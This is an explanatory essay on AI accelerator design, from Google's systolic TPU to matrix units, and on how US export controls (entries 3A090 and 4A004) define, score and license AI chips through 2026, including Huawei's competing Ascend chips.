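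The chip reads each input from memory once, however many columns use it, and never has to store an unfinished total. This saves energy because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than the arithmetic does. The idea dates from the late 1970s, but according to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law*, nobody had made it a commercial success before Google. The 2001 control list nevertheless explicitly covered "systolic array computers", regardless of their speed.

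### How fast the first TPU was

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both in use at Google in 2015. They ran six networks that represented 95 per cent of the company's inference work. On average the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips. The gain over the K80 ranged from nothing for one language network to 60 times for another program.

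The paper's headline energy figure, 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt, excludes the power used by the server that each accelerator plugs into. With the server included, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the K80. Both figures come from Google staff testing their own chip. They left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs, which lacked a form of memory error protection that Google required, but the gap is too wide for that choice to explain.

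Some of the TPU's advantage came from using less precise arithmetic and devoting less space to control circuits. Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Control circuits, which take up much of a CPU or GPU, covered 2 per cent of the TPU. Google's applications also had strict time limits. Its most-used type of network had to return answers within 7 milliseconds, and under that limit the K80 reached 37 per cent of its best throughput, while the TPU reached 80 per cent.

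The TPU's main weakness was its slow memory. The chip read weights at 34 billion bytes a second, about a fifth of the K80's rate, so it had to use each weight it read about 1,350 times to keep the array fully busy. One of the networks used each weight only 64 times. As a result, the TPU's speed ranged from 2.8 to 86 trillion operations a second depending on the network, compared with a peak of 92 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the K80's memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

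### Matrix units in every AI chip

GPUs and TPUs soon became more alike. In 2017 Nvidia built small matrix units, called tensor cores, into its V100 GPU. According to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), these also use a systolic method, except that the weights flow through the grid along with the inputs. Google's second TPU, announced the same year as the V100, had high-bandwidth memory and could train networks as well as run them.

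Other large buyers followed Google. Amazon designs Trainium chips and Microsoft designs Maia. Meta announced four new versions of its own accelerator in March 2026, as reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Broadcom, the American firm that helps Google make TPUs, has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

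These changes gave governments a way to control individual chips, whereas supercomputer rules had applied to complete machines. In 2012 the important chip for AI was in a gaming card, which no government could have tracked. Now it is a data-centre accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars and is sold mostly to a few very large customers. Sastry and colleagues recommend that rules exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, which is possible only because AI chips are now a separate product from consumer ones.

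TPUs have become harder to control in one respect, because some are now in customers' own buildings, where they can be resold or smuggled like GPUs. For about a decade, Google kept its TPUs in its own data centres and only rented them out. It now also sells them, to customers including Apple, Meta and Oracle, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026).

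### The hardware lottery

Whether this arrangement lasts depends on why AI came to rely on matrix multiplication in the first place. Sara Hooker, who was at Google at the time, argues that it may owe a good deal to luck. In a "hardware lottery", a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. The argument has four premises:

1. An idea succeeds only if several things go right at once, and suitable hardware is one of them.
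2. Researchers mostly have to use the chips that exist, because a new one takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop.
3. Companies pay for chips that suit work which already makes money, so new chips favour the ideas that are already winning.
4. The more closely a chip fits those ideas, the worse it runs different ones.

If all four hold, the success of neural networks on today's chips is weak evidence that no better approach exists, and each new generation of accelerators makes it harder to find out whether one does.

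Hooker supports the first two premises with the history of neural networks. Researchers had invented the standard training method by the 1960s and the kind of network that AlexNet belongs to by the 1980s, but few took deep networks seriously until about 2012. CPUs were too slow at the matrix multiplication that these networks require. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but no consumer market paid for improving them. Gamers later paid for the development of GPUs, which happened to suit neural networks. Slow hardware doesn't explain the whole delay, though, because the large collections of labelled images that AlexNet also needed appeared only in the late 2000s.

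*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) challenges the third premise, arguing that researchers can shape hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips still in development and so creating a market for them. Something like this happened with sparsity, the practice of setting many weights to zero and skipping them. Researchers showed that it worked, and chipmakers then added support for it. But sparsity is a refinement of neural networks, so this example doesn't show that chipmakers would support a real departure from them.

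Hooker's main example for the fourth premise is the capsule network, an image recogniser designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have been any better with chips designed for them, and Hooker accepts that such questions are hard to answer.

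*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It suggests that they may be crowding out text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. This is a poor example, since most text-diffusion models are transformers and run on the same matrix units. A method that hardly uses matrix multiplication would be a fairer test. No leading model works that way, but one would also expect that if Hooker were right.

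### Fast lanes and slow lanes

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth explain the same shift through economics. For decades, CPUs sold to a broad market, and those sales paid for better chips, which attracted more buyers. A specialised chip had to earn back its design costs from a much smaller market before CPUs caught up.

How long that took depended on how fast CPUs were improving. At their best they gained 48 per cent a year in performance for the money, so a specialised chip that started out twice as fast lost its lead in less than two years. Between 2008 and 2013 the gain was only 8 per cent a year, and the same lead would have lasted nine. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a designer would have to make for specialisation to pay:

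| CPU improvement per year | If the special chip is 100 times as fast | If it is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8% | 15,000 | 81,000 |

As users with suitable work switch to specialized chips, less money remains for improving CPUs. CPUs then improve even more slowly, and more users switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane for work that has its own chips and a slow lane for everything else. The slow lane includes databases, which specialized chips speed up very little, and scientists whose projects are too small to pay for a chip of their own.

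AI has moved into the fast lane. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly ten times the larger figure in the table's bottom row. The comparison is rough because a TPU now competes with GPUs, which still improve quickly. But at these volumes a designer can justify a chip that has only a modest advantage. Google plans to offer four variants of its current TPU in 2027, two of them reconfigured versions of the others.

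The split also helps explain why export controls on AI chips are possible. AI chips now have their own market, whereas the supercomputers of the 1990s used the same processors as office workstations. Thompson and Spanuth also noticed that rising costs were driving firms out of advanced manufacturing. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by about 2016. They calculated that if the trends continued, there would be room for only one company by sometime between 2026 and 2032, but they offered this to show that the trends could not continue. Samsung and Intel still run advanced factories alongside TSMC.

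### Who makes the world's AI computing capacity

Leading AI no longer depends on one company's chip design. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, choosing among them by task. Developers with enough money and engineers can therefore avoid depending on one brand of accelerator. Hooker's deeper concern about a hardware lottery remains, because all these chips are built for dense matrix multiplication, in which the chip uses every weight, even those that are zero. Similarly, several companies make chips for what Thompson and Spanuth call the fast lane, but these chips have not split into incompatible kinds of computing.

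Because the chips do the same arithmetic, analysts can add up their computing capacity. Epoch AI measures it in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that by late 2025 Nvidia had supplied over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by this measure, and about half of the roughly 20 million chips.

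Nvidia's share of new chips is a little lower, at 62.5 per cent of the computing power that the main designers shipped between April and June 2026, compared with 25.4 per cent for Google, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. TPU shipments, measured by computing power, doubled in the following quarter. Nvidia has only 28 per cent of the capacity in the large AI laboratories' announced deals for computing from 2026 onwards, according to a J.P. Morgan count reported by Exame. That count is in gigawatts of planned electrical power, and much of the capacity has not been built yet.

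The shares also depend on what analysts measure. Epoch AI's second index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and communication between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 per cent of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity on this index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The index is also theoretical. In a test with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the predicted speed. Still, regulators who score chips by peak computing power alone could badly misjudge their capacity for inference.

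### What holds the design in place

Software is one reason developers stay with the chips they have. Programmers have been tuning code for Nvidia's GPUs since 2007, and code tuned for one chip often runs poorly on another. Google reduced this problem for its own staff by making the TPU's software compatible with programs written for CPUs and GPUs. The code for each of the six networks in the 2017 test was only 100 to 1,500 lines long, and Google's software translated it for the chip. Few other organisations can afford to develop such software. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that research papers still mostly cite Nvidia hardware, although mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year, to 472.

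High-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. New chipmakers that need it must compete with Nvidia and Google for supply from the three companies that make it. But the shortage also favors chips designed to work without high-bandwidth memory, such as those of the American firms Groq and Cerebras.

A new kind of hardware also has to be cheap enough to compete with machines already bought, whose owners now pay only for electricity and upkeep. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Developers keep using a leading chip for frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release.

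### What could loosen it

Limited electricity supply could lead AI developers to move away from today's chip design. The best chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, but companies are installing them so fast that total electricity use keeps rising. Where the grid cannot supply more power, a developer can expand only by doing more computation per watt, and might accept an unfamiliar chip that makes this possible.

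One of the easiest ways to make accelerators faster is also running out. Halving the number of bits used to represent each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and over the past decade AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. If GPUs start to improve more slowly, Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning about CPUs will apply to them too, and smaller markets will be enough to support a rival.

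A different dominant algorithm would change more. Hooker points to the brain, which has 85 billion neurons, uses about as much power as an electric shaver and seems to learn through local adjustments, without the network-wide updates that training now requires. If a method like this outperformed today's networks, accelerators could lose much of their value for frontier AI. Export rules based on matrix arithmetic would then measure the wrong thing, as the vector rate did in 2001.

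AI itself may make it cheaper to change hardware. Hooker mentioned early experiments in which a learning system laid out the components of a chip. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, halving the cost of designing a chip roughly halves the number its maker has to sell. AI systems that rewrite tuned code for a new chip would also weaken Nvidia's software advantage. So far such tools have helped the incumbents as well. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up by 23 per cent a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini, and had simplified a circuit for an upcoming TPU. Cheaper design would probably bring in more chip designers, giving governments more firms to watch. But as long as the new chips need advanced transistors and high-bandwidth memory, their designers will depend on the same few manufacturers.

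## The US definition of a controlled AI chip since 2022

Since October 2022, American export rules have defined a controlled AI chip by numbers that an engineer can work out from a data sheet. The definition is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed the entry or the rules around it every year since, usually because companies had found ways to get useful chips to China that the previous version did not cover. The entry suits today's accelerators well, but it is unclear how its wording applies to chips that compute with light or analogue currents.

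The rules also cover chips made outside the United States if the maker used certain American software or equipment. The bureau maintains that nobody can make advanced chips without these, so TSMC needs a licence to ship a controlled chip from Taiwan to China.

### Speed and connections, October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to export a chip only if it was going to China and met two tests. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to reach 4,800. The bureau wanted to limit China's supercomputers and military AI, which spread their work over many chips, so it made sense to single out chips that exchange data quickly. The bureau presumed that it would refuse most licence applications.

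Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, only just met both tests. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. They did neural-network arithmetic as fast as the originals but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell them there without a licence.

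The 2022 text explicitly covered unconventional hardware. It counted "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units and multiplied their operations by 8, as if they worked on 8-bit numbers. A technical note gave examples, including units that use light, units that communicate in spikes as neurons do, and memristors, which store a value as electrical resistance. The text counted 2N − 1 operations for a unit with N inputs, and treated each stored weight as an input. A literal reading gives 399 operations for an analogue circuit that combines 100 inputs with 100 weights, about twice the 200 that engineers would normally count.

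### Total processing performance and performance density

The bureau rewrote the entry in October 2023. It had learned that chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. Companies had also complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepted the criticism. The new version dropped the connection test and scored chips by total processing performance (TPP):

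TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit inputs by 2-bit weights scores as an 8-bit chip. Exporters add up the scores of all the processing units on a chip, and if the chip supports several bit lengths, they use the one that gives the highest total.

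Nvidia's H200 can perform up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is half as long. AMD's MI325X can perform up to 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,918.

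The other new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, with some silicon left out. The thresholds have not changed since, and they appear in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
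| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph a.1 covers chips that are powerful on their own. The density tests are meant to stop buyers from getting round that limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as the bureau put it in a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily. Suppose a manufacturer divides the A100's design, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 limit, but its area is only 275 square millimetres, so its density is still about 6.0 and paragraph a.2 applies. If the manufacturer divides the design into four, each chip has a TPP of 1,248 and none of the tests covers it. The buyer then needs four times as many chips and a network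 to connect them.

Paragraph b covers weaker data-centre chips. Exporters can ship some of these under an exception instead of a full licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, which matters mainly for gaming cards.

A manufacturer can lower a chip's density by making it bigger. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to avoid paragraph b, more than three times what a lithography machine can print as a single piece. A slower chip needs less silicon. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit in b.1. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 limit in b.2. Nvidia had taken the H100's design and removed most of its arithmetic speed, but the silicon left idle still counted as area.

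The H20 exposed a gap in the new measures, neither of which includes memory. The chip has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from its HBM, more than the H100 can. It reads the 35-billion-weight model in the earlier example in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100. It was therefore poor for training but very good for running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, without changing the thresholds.

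### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

Chinese companies designing their own accelerators also need HBM, and until December 2024 they could buy it freely from the three companies that make nearly all of it. That month, the bureau added paragraph 3A090.c, which restricts HBM exports. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

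The paragraph covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. Each of the H100's five memory stacks delivers about 670 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which works out to about 6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The figure for the memory chips in gaming cards is below 1. The paragraph applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by calling the product something else. It doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a chip that mainly does processing, for which the exporter has to check the processor's own TPP and density.

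### What a factory can verify, January 2025

TPP is easy to calculate for someone who knows the design, but a contract manufacturer may have to rely on what the customer reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that some contracts forbid the manufacturer from analysing the customer's design file, and that a chip's speed is hard to judge even with the file. A customer could also order modest pieces of silicon and have another company package several of them into one powerful chip. In late 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although Huawei had been under strict American controls for years.

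The bureau therefore based a new rule on the process node and the number of transistors, both of which manufacturers can check. When a factory or packaging company ships a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, the bureau presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. A designer whom the bureau has approved or authorised can overturn the presumption by vouching for the chip's TPP and density. So can the factory, or an approved packaging company, by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The bureau had previously told factories to be suspicious of packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the TPP limits.

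Factories can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by the greatest number of transistors that the process fits into a square millimetre. A 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million, so a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres. The estimate is higher than the true count because no design packs every part of a chip that tightly.

### Licences for the H200, January 2026

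In January 2026, after the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its license review policy for China. The definition of a controlled chip stayed the same, but officials now review some applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

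| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is within half a per cent of the TPP limit, and the rule names it as an example of an eligible chip. Officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products, as they did in 2002 when they matched the supercomputer limit to a popular server. The memory limit is an improvement, since an exporter can no longer make a chip with very fast memory eligible by reducing its arithmetic speed.

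The exporter must also meet many other conditions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The sale must not delay any American customer's order, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total exports of a chip to China, measured in TPP, cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped of that chip to customers in the United States. This last condition rules out chips like the H20, because they have no American sales.

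Nvidia said in its second-quarter results that it had begun shipping small batches of H200s to China, worth less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

### Remote access, November 2026

A company in China can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, which the rules on shipping chips did not clearly prevent. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule so that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule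 Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

That is the combined TPP of about 758 H200s. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the European Union's compute threshold. Operators cannot stay below the limit by dividing the chips among several sites that work as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed, so a data centre's owner needs permission before starting to serve Chinese customers on that scale. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the operator files reports.

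Entry 3A090 scores each chip separately, but the bureau now also adds up the chips in a data centre. This is a return to measuring whole installations, as the bureau did with supercomputers. The method works better than in the 1990s because the individual parts are now controlled too. But someone has to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and which companies own those customers.

The rule also tightened the presumption for chip factories. A low transistor count no longer overturns it if an unapproved designer is based in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in Israel also face difficulty, because they cannot qualify as authorised and so depend on the bureau's approval. Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed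 on, unless the buyer is an American-owned company. The bureau also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but which it never enforced. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so details may still change, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How the wording applies to unusual hardware

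Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units", so it excludes a chip with no digital units, however fast. It also excludes machines built from separate lenses and lasers, because they are not integrated circuits. But nearly every analogue or optical AI chip has some digital circuits, for neural network steps other than matrix multiplication. For these mixed chips, it matters whether the analogue arithmetic counts towards TPP.

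Suppose a chip does 350 trillion analogue multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit inputs and has a small digital processor with a TPP of 100. If the analogue part counts, the chip's TPP is (2 × 350 × 8) + 100 = 5,700 and it needs a licence; otherwise its TPP is 100 and it doesn't. The formula supports counting the analogue part, since it requires exporters to add up "all processing units" on the chip and doesn't include the word "digital". However, the bureau removed the paragraph that expressly counted analogue units in 2023, according to the opening summary of that year's rule, which supports excluding it. The bureau presented the rewrite as a simplification, so it may not have intended to exempt analogue chips.

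Bit length is also a problem, because an analogue current doesn't have one. An exporter could instead use the precision of the converters that turn digital numbers into currents. With 4-bit converters, the imaginary chip's analogue part would score 2,800 instead of 5,600. The 2022 text treated every analogue operation as 8-bit, so this problem didn't arise.

The entry also lists "in-memory processors" as an example, alongside GPUs and TPUs. In-memory processors do their arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights. Some are digital and some are analogue, so the example shows only that computing in memory doesn't exempt a chip. The same list appeared in 2022, when analogue units clearly counted. Exporters need a licence for a listed type of chip only if it reaches the thresholds.

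For chips that can process both dense and sparse matrices, TPP uses the speed on dense ones, with no credit for skipping zeros. This is sensible for Nvidia's GPUs, whose brochures advertise doubled speeds on sparse matrices that few real networks achieve, but it could badly underrate a chip designed to skip zeros. A chip with a dense peak of 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,000. If nine in ten weights are zero and the chip skips them all without losing any time, it does the work of a dense chip with a TPP of 40,000. The entry has no instruction for a chip that handles only sparse matrices. It is also unclear how to score a neuromorphic chip that adds up weights when signals arrive and never multiplies.

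Performance density counts only the area of logic chips made with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel. At about 16 nanometres and below, most manufacturers raise the channel into a fin or surround it, which gives better control of the current. Excluding planar silicon stops manufacturers from lowering a chip's density by packaging it with a large piece of cheap planar silicon. But an analogue chip made entirely on an older process has no countable area, so its density, which is TPP divided by that area, is undefined. Such a chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, but the entry does not specify how to treat one with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. It could be read as having no density, which would leave it uncontrolled, or as having unlimited density, which would put it under paragraph a.2. The first reading seems more natural because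 the density tests are aimed at advanced manufacturing.

The bureau's official replies to comments in 2023 settle some borderline cases. For example, telecommunications routers are outside the controls on AI computers. None of the six replies on entry 3A090 deals with analogue, optical or sparse hardware. A company that is unsure can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion, and would be wise to do so before advertising its chip, because exporters must use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A start-up that claims its chip matches several GPUs could therefore bring the chip under control.

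The presumption for factories partly makes up for these gaps, because it doesn't depend on how a chip computes. An optical processor with more than 30 billion transistors, made on an advanced process, would face the same presumption as a GPU. The presumption would not cover an analogue chip made at 40 nanometres.

### Smuggled chips and memory

Buyers who cannot get a licence also use intermediaries. The bureau reported in January 2025 that Chinese companies were persistently using shell companies and foreign subsidiaries to obtain controlled chips. House Democrats are seeking records about an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips and the company Megaspeed, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

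High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also reaches China despite the export controls. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says that Chinese chipmakers have bought HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron on the grey market since December 2024, at higher prices. HBM stacks are smaller than accelerators and harder to trace once a Chinese company has built them into its own product.

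### Huawei's accelerators

Huawei makes the Ascend line of accelerators, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. ServerNews reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says they now outsell Nvidia's products in China. That is Huawei's own estimate, but outside forecasts are consistent with it. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers.

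A single Ascend chip is still much weaker than the best American ones. Huawei says the current 950DT peaks at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 8,000, half the H200's. The older 910C, which combines two pieces of silicon in one package, has a TPP between 12,000 and 13,000. Huawei expects performance to double with each generation, so the 960, due in early 2027, should roughly match the H200, which Nvidia launched in 2024.

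Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" based on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A full-size super-node has 384 chips, so if all of them are full size, they contain at least 384,000. Inc. Russia reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. On paper, those chips would equal about 80,000 H200s, more than a hundred times the computing that the November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre offer Chinese customers without a licence.

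Production is the main limit. Xu admits that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand even in China. Chinese makers raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent within two months in the summer of 2026, mostly because HBM had become scarce and expensive. The 950DT now costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Huawei uses memory of its own design but does not reveal who makes it. No Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume, as Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) explains. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is reportedly making early trial runs of an advanced type without access to EUV lithography.

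Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly for inference, according to Inc. Russia. This is becoming less of a limit on Huawei, because reinforcement learning has made inference a growing part of training.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Companies warned the bureau from the start that controls would help Chinese suppliers. One commenter on the October 2022 rule wrote that China would probably manage to make the advanced chips it needed, though slowly and at great cost. Another said the rules had already given Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials a significant boost. The bureau accepted that Chinese firms might fill the gaps, but replied that it had chosen "key gateway items", which China needed and could not make.

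Later events support what the companies said about demand. Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to buy an Ascend chip that was slower than Nvidia's and ran less software. Now Huawei can offer a guaranteed supply, although Xu concedes that its chips are less powerful than imported ones. DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascend chips easier for others to program, which will in time weaken Nvidia's software advantage. The US government restricted the H20 in 2025, and the Chinese government responded by pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. Relaxing the rules has not reversed the shift, because demand had already moved toward Chinese chips by the time the United States allowed the H200.

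On supply, the evidence favours the bureau. Controls on chips encourage China to make its own, but controls on lithography machines and memory make that harder. Four years after the first rule, Chinese factories still cannot meet domestic demand, and they lack exactly the items the bureau restricted. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. Beijing presses companies to avoid American chips even when they are available, which suggests that unrestricted sales would not have stopped the substitution.

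Both sides could accept that the controls have delayed China and also strengthened its determination to do without American chips, but they would still disagree about whether a few years' delay is worth the loss of influence afterwards. The delay is worth more if AI systems become dangerous or militarily decisive within those years, and less if progress is gradual, because a complete Chinese supply chain would then be outside American control for decades. Entry 3A090 would not apply to a chip made entirely without American technology, whatever its TPP.

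There is less evidence that controls push China towards different kinds of hardware. Huawei has so far copied the usual design with Chinese parts. Its chips multiply matrices digitally and read the weights from stacked memory, and the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, will have 288 gigabytes of memory that transfers 14,400 gigabytes a second. In theory controls should encourage different designs, because a chip that needed neither HBM nor the finest transistors would be worth more to a company that cannot buy them. But a conventional accelerator runs existing models with moderate software changes, while an analogue or optical one would add a second unproven technology to a supply chain that China is still building.

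## Neural, optical and quantum computers on export control lists

Entry 4A004 of the American control list covers "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers" by name. It sets no speed threshold, so slow machines of these kinds need a licence just as fast ones do. The entry dates from the 1990s, long before there was a market for AI chips, so it is a test of controlling a technology by name before it becomes important. In 2024, the United States instead controlled quantum computers by both name and measured performance.

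### Origins of the entry

Neural, optical and quantum computers share an entry in *Computers*, the computer chapter of the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 1998 control list. The American list of 2001, *Category 4*, has the same entry in almost the same words. Members of the Arrangement promise to control everything on the shared list, so other member countries have the entry too.

The entry may be older than 1998. Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls on communist countries. In Hansard's *COCOM talks* (1991), a British minister told Parliament that CoCom was about to cut its industrial list from 80 items to ten categories. CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994. That May, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994) updated American rules to match CoCom's final changes. The rule already listed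 digital computers under 4A03, which later became 4A003. The entry next to 4A003 could easily have come from CoCom as well. British rules of the early 1990s also listed "neural network integrated circuits" among types of chip.

Officials have had to keep rewriting the measured limits in the neighbouring entry, while the three names have stayed the same:

| List | Digital computers | Graphics accelerators (3D vectors per second) | Systolic, neural and optical computers |
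|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, 1998 | Above 2,000 MTOPS | Above 3 million | All |
| United States, 2001 | Above 6,500 MTOPS | Above 200 million | All |
| United States, 2026 | Above 70 weighted teraflops | No limit of this kind | All |

### What the names mean in law

The older lists put the three names in double quotation marks to show that a separate glossary defined them. The entry itself now contains the definitions. They probably moved in October 2018, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) revised 4A004 and 49 other entries, and took many terms out of the glossary because only one entry used each of them. The current wording is in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), a continuously updated online copy of the regulations.

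The August 2026 text defines a systolic array computer as one in which the flow and modification of data is "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". Logic gates are the tiny circuits that combine individual bits. Google's TPU is the best-known example of what engineers call a systolic array, but it doesn't fit this definition because its users can choose which numbers go through its grid of cells but can't rearrange the gates inside them. A field-programmable gate array comes much closer because its owner can rewire the chip's logic after buying it, though few engineers would call it systolic.

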